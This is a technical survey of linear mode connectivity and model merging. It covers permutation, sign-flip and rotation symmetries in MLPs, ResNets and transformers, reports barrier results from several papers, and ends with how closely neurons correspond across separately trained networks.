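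A permutation also works for close relatives of the networks it came from. Frankle and colleagues had found that copies of a network that share the early part of training end up linearly connected. Here, the copies branched off from A and B at various points and trained on batches in a new order. If they branched off after about the fifth epoch, the permutation computed for A and B aligned the copies as well. The same was true of sparse versions of the networks, made by repeatedly removing small weights and retraining. The permutation from the full networks gave lower barriers than matching the sparse versions directly, which is another case where the algorithm missed a better answer. (Whether the pattern of surviving weights can itself move from one network to another is a question for later.)

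In the strong version of the conjecture, one ordering of each network's units works for every pair of networks. To test this, the researchers trained three unrelated networks, A, B and C. They matched A and B separately to C, then measured the barrier between A and B. It fell as the networks got wider, but stayed much higher than when they matched A and B directly. They take the drop as a sign that the strong version might hold for very wide networks, but so far the evidence is much better for matching two networks at a time.

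### Why narrow networks are harder

Width helps in nearly all of these experiments, and sampling may explain why. Suppose the hidden units in A and B are independent draws from the same distribution. When the networks are narrow, some units in A may have no close match in B, but when they are wide enough, almost every unit does.

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2024) proves this for networks with one hidden layer. If the layer is wide enough and the training steps are small enough, then with high probability two networks trained independently with SGD can be linearly connected by permuting the hidden units of one of them. The proof uses a regime in which the units of a very wide network evolve almost independently, and its standard form assumes a bounded nonlinearity, which excludes relu. For deeper networks, the result assumes that the units are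 independent, and the required width can grow exponentially from one layer to the next, far beyond any practical network. The required width grows more slowly if the weights vary mainly in a few directions. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, by Zhan, Li and Wu, studies relu networks with one hidden layer that learn to copy a fixed "teacher" network. As the width m grows, the barrier falls, rises, then falls again, eventually at least as fast as 1/√m. Neither theory covers ordinary deep networks after training.

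*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* reports finding no permutation that removes the barrier between narrow networks, and suggests that their solutions differ by more than a permutation. This is weak evidence, because there are so many permutations that the search may have missed one that works. Ainsworth and colleagues leave both explanations open.

*Debugging ReBasin*, from 2026, separates some of the possible causes. It first translates between the two networks' activations as they run, without requiring that the translation fit into the weights, and then adds the constraints of a real weight average one by one. In a ResNet, each block adds its output to a running total that later blocks take as input, so all the layers that add to the same total must order its channels in the same way. For narrow ResNet-20s on CIFAR-100, most of the damage came from having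 to use a single alignment at several positions along this total. A better search for permutations can therefore help only to a limited extent. Learned translations also did better than ones computed by formula in narrow networks, though the gap closed as width increased.

Transformers have a similar running total and additional symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligned transformers using more than permutations and found low- and zero-barrier paths between them.

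### Wide networks that need no matching

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that averaging very wide networks can work with no matching at all, although width is usually thought to help because a wider layer allows more permutations, which makes a good one more likely. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy at the midpoint fell below the average of the two originals. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network of fully connected layers, and Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

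| Network and data | Width | No permutation | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Each figure is an average over three merges, and some vary a lot between merges, so the apparent harm from weight matching may not be reliable. But the main result doesn't depend on that comparison. Shuffling the units at random before averaging also left accuracy high, so the units can't just have been in matching order already.

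For example, suppose networks A and B both compute relu(x) and have two hidden units, but A uses only the first unit and B only the second. A's incoming and outgoing weights are both (1, 0), and B's are both (0, 1). The averaged weights are (½, ½) in both places, so the output is ¼ relu(x) + ¼ relu(x), or half the correct answer. Each network's computation survives in its own unit, at a quarter of its original strength. In a classifier, halving every class's score doesn't change which class scores highest.

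Ito and colleagues found much the same thing in their trained networks. Most units in the very wide layers were nearly inactive, and the active units in A were mostly in different positions from those in B. When they applied one network's weights to the other's activations, the result was small. The activations in each layer of the averaged network are therefore approximately the sum of the two networks' activations, halved once for every layer up to that point. As a result, the averaged network ranks the classes much as an ensemble that averages the two networks' outputs would.

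The shrinking scores do affect the loss, because they make the network's probabilities less confident. To get loss barriers near zero, Ito and colleagues had to multiply the scores by a constant, which they chose using a fifth of the test set. They also needed strong weight decay. The averages worked well with a coefficient of 0.003, but with 0.0001 large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and the two networks' computations interfered with each other. It is too early to say whether these results apply to larger models, since the experiments used small image datasets and extreme widths.

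### The features of an averaged network

When matching does work, averaging the two networks' weights also approximately averages their activations. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) calls this layerwise linear feature connectivity. At the midpoint, each layer of the averaged network approximately produces ½(hA + hB), where hA and hB are that layer's activations in A and in the reordered B.

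This is surprising, because a network's output is far from linear in its weights. Suppose it is true of one layer, and let WA and WB be the weights leading to the next. Ignoring biases, the averaged network computes

½(WA + WB) · ½(hA + hB) = ¼ (WA hA + WB hB + WA hB + WB hA).

The last two terms apply one network's weights to the other's activations. If their sum equals that of the first two, the expression becomes ½(WA hA + WB hB), the average of what the two networks compute. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* calls this condition commutativity. The relu of the average must also be close to the average of the relus, and the two are equal wherever the networks' values have the same sign. If both conditions hold at every layer, each layer's features in the averaged network are close to the average of the two networks' features.

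Commutativity fails in the unmatched networks of Ito and colleagues. The mixed terms are close to zero, which leaves ¼(WA hA + WB hB) and explains the extra factor of ½ per layer.

The averaging of features is enough to explain a low barrier. If it holds up to the last layer, the averaged network's output is the average of the two networks' outputs. For a convex loss, such as the usual classification loss, the loss of an averaged output is never more than the average of the two losses. It doesn't follow that matched units are the same. Moving all the terms of the commutativity condition to one side gives

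(WA − WB)(hA − hB) = 0,

so the networks can differ in both weights and activations, provided that the difference in weights cancels out the difference in activations.

A weight average still only approximates an ensemble. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) tested points close to the original networks rather than the midpoint between them. At each of several widths, they trained 100 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and matched them in 50 pairs. Moving a network a small part of the way towards its matched partner raised its accuracy by an average of 0.05 percentage points at 4 times the standard width, 0.12 at 8 times and 0.18 at 16 times, where the move was about a tenth of the way. Moving towards an unmatched partner slightly reduced accuracy, and moving in a random direction made almost no difference. The gain therefore seems to depend on moving towards a matched, trained network.

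There is only weak evidence that the move transfers some of what the partner has learned, as ensembling would. At 16 times the standard width, the small move corrected about 60 test images per network. The partner already classified 41 of these correctly, but an unrelated network did so for 39. Near the original network, the move also changed the outputs in quite a different direction from ensembling, and a true ensemble gained about 0.8 points, several times as much as the move did. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the partner acts as a kind of informed regularizer, sharpening the network's existing decisions without adding new answers from the partner, but they leave the cause open.

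### Whether a low barrier means a shared mechanism

A low barrier between two networks may not show that they work in the same way. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) studies this connection. It defines a network's mechanisms by which changes to the input leave its predictions unchanged, and calls two networks mechanistically similar if those changes are the same for both. For example, two photo classifiers are dissimilar if changing the background affects the predictions of one but not the other.

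Lubana and colleagues trained some classifiers on images with an artificial cue that gave away the class, such as a small box whose position depended on the label. They trained others on images without the cue, so those networks didn't rely on it. The straight line between the two kinds of network crossed a loss barrier, although curved low-loss paths could connect them. The researchers also found that a network that relied on the cue could still do so after fine-tuning on new data.

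One conjecture is that if two trained networks have no low-loss straight path between them, even after allowing for reordering, they use different mechanisms. Equivalently, networks with similar mechanisms always have a low-loss straight path between them after reordering. Inferring a shared mechanism from a low barrier would require the converse, that connected networks have similar mechanisms, which the conjecture doesn't claim. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* summarizes the work behind the conjecture in this converse direction, saying it verified that mechanistically dissimilar networks cannot be linearly connected. That describes the cue experiments fairly, but it isn't true in general.

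Consider a network with two inputs, u and v, that computes relu(w1 u + w2 v). In the training data, u and v are always positive and equal, and the correct output is u. Network A has weights (1, 0), so it uses only u. Network B has weights (0, 1), so it uses only v. A fraction λ of the way from A to B, the network computes

relu((1 − λ)u + λv),

which equals u on all the training data. The barrier is exactly zero, and even the hidden activations are identical. But if we change v and leave u alone, B's output changes and A's doesn't, so they are dissimilar by Lubana and colleagues' definition. These weights are hand-built, and SGD might well find a mixture of the two instead. Still, measuring the barrier on data where u and v always agree can't reveal which of them a network uses.

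The wide networks of Ito and colleagues are a more realistic example of why a low barrier doesn't show that two networks use the same method. Their barriers are low even though the active units of A and B mostly sit in different positions. An average that runs two computations side by side would work just as well if the computations used different methods, as long as both usually gave the right answer.

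A high barrier isn't a safe guide either. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that classify points in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The correct label is positive when x1 < 0 and x2 > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two relu units. A checks x2 in its first layer and x1 in its second, while B checks them in the opposite order. Working through the weights shows that both compute exactly

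−relu(x1) − relu(−x2)

everywhere in the square, and both label a point positive when this is at least zero. They therefore have the same invariances. Yet none of the four possible orderings of B's units connects it to A. With two of the orderings, the midpoint network labels every point negative. With the other two, it labels a point positive whenever x2 is at least as large as x1. Either way, it gets a quarter of the square wrong.

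Ainsworth and colleagues use this example to show that the 2021 conjecture needs its restriction to solutions that SGD finds. Lubana and colleagues' conjecture needs a similar restriction, because two networks in the example have the same invariances but no straight low-loss path between them.

More generally, networks in the same basin of the loss landscape can use different algorithms. In the example with u and v, a single flat stretch contains a network that uses only u, one that uses only v, and every mixture of the two. Conversely, reordered copies of a network carry out the same computation but can have a barrier between them.

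## Why transformers need more than permutations

Most of the networks discussed so far have been plain layered networks or convolutional image classifiers. Reordering their hidden units leaves the function they compute unchanged, but few other changes to the weights do. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, allow many more such changes, so two transformers can differ in ways that reordering can't undo.

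### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, short pieces of text or small patches of an image. For each token it keeps a list of d numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for that token. Each block computes an update from this list and adds it to the list. At the end, an output matrix turns the list into scores, called logits, for the possible answers.

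A transformer has two kinds of block. An MLP block is an ordinary hidden layer, with one matrix leading into its units and another leading back to the residual stream. An attention block contains several heads, which move information between tokens. Each head multiplies the receiving token's residual vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and each possible source token's residual vector by W_K to get a key. The inner product of query and key determines how much weight each source gets. The head then takes the weighted average of the source vectors, multiplies it by W_V and W_O, and adds the result to the receiving token's residual stream.

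Transformers also normalize the residual vector x, usually just before a block reads it. The two common methods are

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / std(x) + β
RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x)

Here rms(x) is the square root of the average squared entry of x, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The learned gains γ and offsets β each have one number per coordinate. BERT and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, while Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm.

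### Heads and MLP units

As in any other network, reordering the hidden units of an MLP block, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. Many recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each unit's activation is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear value. In a gated MLP, multiplying a unit's value by any nonzero number, even a negative one, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged.

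Heads can change places too, because the block simply adds up their outputs. The four matrices of a head have to move together.

Inside a head there is much more freedom. The score between receiving token t and source token s is

(W_Q x_t)ᵀ (W_K x_s) = x_tᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_s,

so it depends only on the product W_Qᵀ W_K. Take any invertible matrix M, replace W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K, and the two changes cancel. In the same way, one can replace W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ for any invertible N. It follows that a single entry of a query or key has no fixed meaning, and that heads should be compared by their products rather than by their raw weights. Some models restrict M. Llama, for example, rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, and M must be compatible with that.

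### One ordering for the whole residual stream

As in a ResNet, the blocks of a transformer share one running total, the residual stream x, so they must all use the same coordinates. Suppose we replace x with Gx, where G is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection, with GᵀG = I). Every matrix W that reads from the stream then becomes WGᵀ, and every matrix W that writes to it becomes GW. The simplest choice for G is a permutation, but the entire model shares one G, whereas each MLP block has its own permutation of its hidden units.

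*Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (Verma and Elbayad, 2024) was an early attempt to align transformers using only permutations. Verma and Elbayad took five BERT models that differed in initialization and data order, and merged all ten pairs. To match heads, they found the best permutation of the dimensions inside each possible pair of heads, then used the resulting scores to decide which heads to pair. The loss barrier was 4.31 when they matched the MLP units and averaged the attention weights without aligning them. It fell to 4.13 when they permuted dimensions inside heads but left the heads in their original order, and to 3.71 when they matched the heads as well. This was still a very high barrier, and the average correlation between matched features never exceeded 0.3.

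When Verma and Elbayad tested the residual stream separately, permuting it based on activations raised the barrier from 4.95 to between 7.3 and 7.6. They blame the need to share one permutation across the whole model. They also tried a separate permutation at each point along the stream, which gave a barrier of 9.38, but that changes what the model computes, so it isn't a fair test of their explanation.

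### Sign flips

A permutation is only one kind of orthogonal matrix, and which others are allowed depends on the normalization.

Flipping the signs of any set of coordinates of x leaves rms(x) unchanged, because the squares of the entries stay the same. RMSNorm therefore divides each entry by the same number as before and multiplies it by the same gain, so its output is the old output with the same signs flipped. The matrices that take this output as input can flip the signs back.

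LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which changes when only some coordinates flip sign. Take two coordinates with gains of 1 and no offsets. LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), since the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If we flip the second sign, the vector becomes (3, −1), with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. LayerNorm again gives (1, −1), but we needed (1, 1), the original output with its second sign flipped. Flipping every sign works because the mean flips too, provided the offsets β also change sign.

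An RMSNorm transformer with d residual coordinates has 2^d · d! ways to reorder them and flip their signs without changing its output, while a LayerNorm transformer has only 2 · d!. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) derives this and checks it on real models. Random signed permutations (reorderings with sign flips) changed the logits of three RMSNorm models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. In GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, flipping signs independently changed the logits by as much as 106.

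### Rotations

A rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so it doesn't change rms(x). RMSNorm would therefore allow any rotation if it had no gains.

Let n be the normalized vector before the gains are applied, and let D be the diagonal matrix with the gains on its diagonal, so that the output is D n. After a rotation Q, the normalized vector is Q n and the output should be Q D n. The new gain matrix must therefore be Q D Qᵀ. With gains of 2 and 1 and a rotation of 45 degrees, this is

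| | |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |

RMSNorm stores one gain per coordinate, so it can't represent the two off-diagonal entries that rotating a pair of coordinates can add to the gain matrix. If all the gains in the diagonal matrix D differ, an orthogonal matrix Q keeps Q D Qᵀ diagonal only when Q is a signed permutation. Two coordinates with equal gains could be rotated into each other, but all the normalization layers share one residual stream, so the two coordinates would need equal gains in every layer. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public models and found none.

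We can avoid this by moving the gains into the next matrix, W. Since W D n = (W D) n, we can store W D in place of W and set all the gains to 1. The model computes the same function as before, but its normalization layers no longer scale the coordinates differently, so any rotation is allowed.

The same trick works for LayerNorm. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix, C = I − (1/d) 11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones. We can fold C into the matrices that write to the residual stream, and fold the offsets into the biases that follow. This leaves RMSNorm without gains. We can therefore rotate the residual stream of a LayerNorm transformer freely after rewriting it this way, although in its original form we can't flip the sign of even one coordinate.

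### Matching when the signs are unknown

Activation matching needs a small change to handle sign flips. Let C_ij now be the correlation between coordinate i in A and coordinate j in B. We want a pairing π and signs s_i that maximize

Σ s_i C_iπ(i).

For any pairing, the best sign is the sign of the correlation, which makes each term |C_iπ(i)|. So we can run the Hungarian algorithm on the absolute correlations and read off the signs afterwards. Sweeney calls this sign-marginalized matching.

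Suppose A has four uncorrelated coordinates and B is a copy with the signs of the last two flipped. The correlations between true partners are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and all other correlations are 0. Without the absolute values, the correct pairing has a total of 0, while swapping the last two coordinates gives 2, the highest possible total. Ordinary matching therefore gets the first two right and the last two wrong, because a flipped coordinate's true partner is its worst-scoring candidate. With random signs, about half the coordinates are flipped, so ordinary matching pairs only about half of the coordinates correctly, no matter how much data it has.

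This calculation assumes uncorrelated coordinates, which real models don't have, but the measured figures are very close to its result. Sweeney applied random signed permutations to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tried to undo them. Ordinary matching recovered 49.4 to 49.9% of the pairing, while sign-marginalized matching recovered all of it from the same activations.

Correcting the order of the coordinates but not their signs can be worse than not aligning at all. Averaging a weight with its own negative gives zero, so the merged model loses that coordinate. In one test, Sweeney interpolated between Llama-2-7B and a copy that had its coordinates reordered and signs flipped, then was fine-tuned on code for 50 steps. The barrier was 6.14 with no alignment, 7.69 after undoing only the permutation, and 0.00 after undoing the sign flips as well.

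All these tests used disguised copies of a single model. Sweeney also ran a small test on two independently trained models, each with four layers, 256 residual coordinates and about 10 million parameters. They were trained on Wikipedia text for 1,000 steps from different seeds. The barrier, measured above the straight line between the two endpoint losses as Entezari and colleagues did, was 1.68 without alignment, 0.66 with the best permutation and 0.42 with the best signed permutation.

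The signed version had more maps to choose from, but this didn't guarantee a lower barrier, because it chose by correlation and not by loss. Its better result is still weak evidence, since it comes from one pair of small, briefly trained models. About half of the matched pairs had a negative sign, which is about what random flips would produce. That proportion isn't evidence, however, because Sweeney got the same one in a separate comparison of larger models after scrambling which token's activations went with which.

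### Learning a rotation from the loss

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, the first work to find zero-barrier paths between independently trained transformers, sorts function-preserving changes into four classes:

- **Permutations** apply wherever a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately.
- **Semi-permutations** can also split a unit into weighted parts. They work for relu, because relu(x) = relu(αx) + relu((1 − α)x) for any α between 0 and 1, and for attention heads.
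- **Orthogonal maps** apply to the residual stream once the gains have been folded away.
- **Invertible maps** apply between two linear steps, as inside an attention head.

Not every class contains the one before it, although the paper presents them that way. Splitting a unit in half doesn't preserve lengths, so it isn't an orthogonal map. As defined, semi-permutations are also just ordinary permutations when both networks have the same number of units, so they matter mainly for matching a network to a wider one.

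The method starts with a version of weight matching. For the residual stream, it collects all the weights that read from or write to the stream into two tall matrices, R_A and R_B, and finds the orthogonal matrix O that minimizes ‖R_A − R_B O‖². To solve this exactly, it factors R_BᵀR_A as U Σ Vᵀ, where U and Vᵀ are rotations or reflections and Σ is a stretch along the axes. The best O is U Vᵀ. The method then matches heads by comparing their products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, and matches MLP units with the Hungarian algorithm. Because each result depends on the others, it repeats the procedure a few times.

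The second stage, learned matching, adjusts these maps to lower the loss of the merged model. It works much like the straight-through method of Ainsworth and colleagues, but it also learns the rotation. It trains an unconstrained matrix for each map instead of auxiliary weights, and at every step it uses the nearest permutation (for heads and MLP units) or orthogonal matrix (for the residual stream). It also mixes the two models in a random proportion between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of always equally. The maps never change what B computes on its own, so learning them affects only how well the merged model performs.

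The experiments used small models with six layers and eight heads. The Vision Transformers, which classify images, had 256 residual coordinates, and the GPT-2-style language models had 512. The table shows the barriers on test data, measured as the height of the loss above the line between the endpoint losses. In the row marked "permutations only", the map for the residual stream had to be a permutation too.

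| Method | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The activation matching here, which is Verma and Elbayad's method, barely helped. Allowing rotations removed a moderate barrier for the image models. For the language models, the barrier fell to 0.41, which is low but still means that the merged model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) is about 1.5 times what would be expected from the endpoints.

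Learning surprisingly left the permutations of heads and MLP units essentially as weight matching had set them, and changed the rotation of the residual stream by only fairly small angles. But the starting point was crucial. The Vision Transformers reached zero barrier within one or two passes through the data when learning started from weight matching, but still had a barrier after 15 passes when it started from no alignment.

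Rotations can also align models of different widths. A tall matrix with orthonormal columns can embed a residual stream of 256 coordinates in one of 512 without changing the function the model computes. In merges of Vision Transformers with these two widths, the loss rose near the smaller model, but mixtures closer to the larger one had no barrier.

### Billion-parameter models

These models were small and trained for the purpose. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the same idea to public models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their two main changes were to learn the invertible maps inside attention heads as well, and to transform both models instead of holding one fixed. They kept the permutations of heads and MLP units that weight matching had found, because letting them change made no difference.

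The next table gives their barriers, this time measured above the average of the endpoint losses. The Vision Transformers (ViT) classify ImageNet pictures, and the Pythia language models are tested on WikiText, a dataset of Wikipedia text. The two models in each pair differ in their training data. For example, one Pythia model was trained on a large text collection and the other on a version with the duplicates removed.

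| Method | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 6.57 | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.50 | 6.48 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Earlier learned matching | 2.00 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Li and Shen, one model transformed | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Li and Shen, both models transformed | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Weight matching had removed most of the barrier for the small Vision Transformers, but here it barely lowered the barrier by itself. Much of the gain over the earlier method came from the maps inside heads. Without them, the barrier rose from 0.82 to 1.48 for ViT-Base and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M.

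Transforming both models also lowered the barrier, even though Li and Shen prove that it can't produce any merged model that transforming only one couldn't. If G_A and G_B are the rotations of the two models, rotating only B by the difference between them gives the same merged function. The lower barrier must therefore come from an easier search. So the one-sided barriers were higher than they needed to be, and the two-sided ones may be as well.

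The barrier can be low even between large models. For the largest Pythia models, with 6.9 billion parameters, the barrier fell from 3.74 to 0.18. For a pair of OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 8.10 to 1.53. At 1.53, the worst mixture still has more than four times the perplexity of the endpoints.

The Pythia figures look better than they are. The two endpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter pair have perplexities of about 13 on WikiText. Perplexity falls to 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line and reaches 15.7 in the middle. The dip probably occurs because Li and Shen fitted the maps on WikiText. Fitting can adapt the mixtures to that kind of text, but it can't improve the endpoints, because the maps leave their functions unchanged. The barrier of 0.18 thus compares adapted mixtures with unadapted endpoints. Measured from the lowest point on the line, the loss rises by 0.48.

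The merged models do much worse than the originals on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B answered 84% correctly, the merged model 64%, and a plain average 36%. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, accuracy fell from 71% to 56%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText doesn't guarantee that other abilities survive, and suggest that fitting the maps on more data might help.

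### Mixtures of experts

Many large language models replace some MLP blocks with a mixture of experts, which is a set of smaller networks and a gate that combines their outputs. The gate computes a score w_i · x + b_i for each expert i, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. In the sparse version, only the k experts with the highest scores run.

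Reordering the experts along with their gate weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. So does adding the same vector to every w_i and the same number to every b_i, because this shifts all the scores for a given input equally, which changes neither the softmax weights nor which experts are selected. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the gate has no other symmetries when more than one expert is active, though the hidden units inside each expert can still be reordered. They also found low-loss straight paths between independently trained mixtures, both dense and sparse, after aligning them with permutations alone.

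Their theorem for sparse gates implies that two models can compute exactly the same function even if their matched experts disagree on inputs for which the gate never selects them. Checking whether two experts do the same job therefore requires comparing them on the inputs they receive.

### What a rotation does to single coordinates

Rotations lower barriers, but they have a cost for interpretability. Suppose a researcher finds that coordinate 1 of the residual stream matters for some behaviour, and tests this by setting it to zero. With a signed permutation, the same test in the aligned model is to set one other coordinate to zero. With a rotation there may be no such coordinate. Take the 45-degree rotation

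y1 = (x1 − x2)/√2, y2 = (x1 + x2)/√2.

Setting x1 to zero turns (y1, y2) into ((y1 − y2)/2, (y2 − y1)/2), which changes both coordinates. In a model with 4,096 residual coordinates, editing one coordinate can correspond to a small change in all 4,096 transformed coordinates. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only orthogonal maps that always turn an edit of k coordinates into another edit of k coordinates.

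Rotating the residual stream changes only the stream itself, however. The matrices that read from the stream undo the rotation, so the queries, keys and MLP activations stay exactly the same. A circuit made of heads and MLP units therefore keeps the same components. Directions in the residual stream, such as steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features, also remain well defined, because they can be rotated along with the model.

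Single residual coordinates may be meaningful even though a model works equally well after a rotation, because training doesn't treat all directions alike. The gains act on each coordinate separately, and AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, tracks the average squared gradient of each weight separately. Sweeney shows that these averages carry over to a model with reordered and flipped coordinates, but not in general to a rotated one. A rotated copy therefore computes the same function as the original, but the two would generally diverge if training continued.

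It would help to know how much the rotations found by these methods mix coordinates. Sweeney proposes measuring this by finding the signed permutation closest to the rotation and averaging the absolute values of the rotation's entries at the matched positions. The result is 1 if the map only reorders and flips coordinates, and 0.71 for the 45-degree rotation above. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* looked instead at the eigenvalues of the map that weight matching found. They were spread almost evenly around the unit circle, which the paper takes as a sign of a largely arbitrary rotation. But a permutation that moves all the coordinates in one long cycle also has evenly spread eigenvalues, so they don't distinguish mixing from reordering.

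The better evidence for mixing is that the barrier on CIFAR-10 was 0.45 with permutations only and zero with rotations. That comparison didn't include signed permutations, so some of the improvement may have come from sign flips alone. Sweeney's test on independently trained models included sign flips but not rotations.

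## How closely units correspond across training runs

Rotating a transformer's residual stream leaves the activations of its MLP units unchanged, so we can still ask whether a unit in one model has a counterpart in another. To answer this, we need to know how well each pair matches and how well it would match by chance. An assignment algorithm gives every unit a partner even when all the candidates are bad, and the total score can be high because of a few excellent pairs even if many others are poor.

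### Telling real matches from forced ones

Most studies score a pair of units by the correlation between their activations. The correlation is 1 if the activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Choosing the best of many candidates inflates this score. Suppose we compare one unit in A with 4,096 unrelated units in B, and the activations are roughly normally distributed. With 100 examples, the low end of what Singh and Jaggi typically used for matching, the best correlation would be about 0.35 by chance. With 10,000 examples, it would be about 0.04.

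A stricter rule keeps a pair only if the units are mutual nearest neighbours, so that each is the other's best match. Unlike an assignment algorithm, this rule can leave units without partners, but it still accepts some pairs that match by chance. Suppose both layers have n units and all the scores are independent random numbers. A pair qualifies if its score is the highest of the 2n − 1 scores in its row and column of the table, which has probability 1/(2n − 1). There are n² pairs, so about n/2 of them would qualify even though no units actually correspond.

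Researchers therefore run the same procedure on cases that should contain no learned correspondence. They can shuffle the inputs, comparing A's response to one sentence with B's response to another. This keeps each unit's typical activations but breaks any link between the networks. They can also use untrained networks to see whether the architecture and data alone produce matches.

A third baseline replaces B's units with random mixtures of them, which together carry essentially the same information as the original layer. If a unit in A matches a mixture as well as it matches any single unit, the two networks may share information but divide it differently among their units.

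### Single units and shared subspaces

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made an early attempt to measure how many units have counterparts. They trained four image classifiers with five convolutional layers on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. All four reached 58.6 to 58.9% accuracy. They then computed the correlation between every pair of units in the same layer of two networks, using the whole validation set.

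Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. The first, a semi-matching, pairs each unit in the first network with its most correlated unit in the second, even if another unit already has that partner. The second is a one-to-one matching. The two methods agreed for most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks sometimes use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

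Many units had no good partner at all, especially in the fourth layer:

| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations, gave much the same picture.

A unit without a match might still be a simple combination of units in the other network. If it is an even mix of k uncorrelated units with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is 1/√k, or 0.5 for a mix of four. Li and colleagues looked for such combinations by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other, with a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes most of them to zero.

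In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each unit almost as well as all of them did, with an error of 0.39 instead of 0.37. The first layer needed 4.7 units on average, and the error rose from 0.17 to 0.24. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The experiment doesn't show whether the networks learned different things in those layers or the prediction method failed.

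When Li and colleagues grouped the first-layer units by how well they predicted one another, many of the smallest groups were pairs with one unit from each network. Some larger groups had four units from each network, and the two sets of four spanned about the same four-dimensional subspace. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn the same small subspaces but don't always represent them with the same axes. Where the axes differ, a permutation can't line up the units, but a rotation within the subspace might.

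### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied a similar test to the MLP neurons of language models. They used five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds, and ran them on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron i in the first model, they found the most correlated neuron j in each of the other four. They then subtracted the best correlation with a random mixture of neurons:

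excess(i) = average over the other models of [max over j of ρ(i, j) − max over mixtures r of ρ(i, r)].

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The figure was about 4.2% for GPT-2 small and 1.3% for Pythia-160M, another small language model.

These numbers look much worse than those for the image classifiers, but the criteria are different. If the best mixture has a correlation of 0.3 with some neuron, that neuron needs a partner with a correlation above 0.8 to count as universal. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is obviously right. Their test is more lenient than one-to-one matching in that it searches every layer and lets two neurons share a partner, though a neuron's best match was usually at a similar depth.

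Neurons that had a close match in one of the other four models tended to have one in all four. For the universal neurons, the correlation with the best match was on average only about 0.1 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar.

Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. Some respond to a particular letter and to words that begin with it, and one responds when the previous token contains a comma. Others track position in the text or respond to medical writing. The researchers also found neurons with recognizable effects on the output. One lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Some make the model's predictions more or less certain, and others effectively switch an attention head off by making it attend to the first token.

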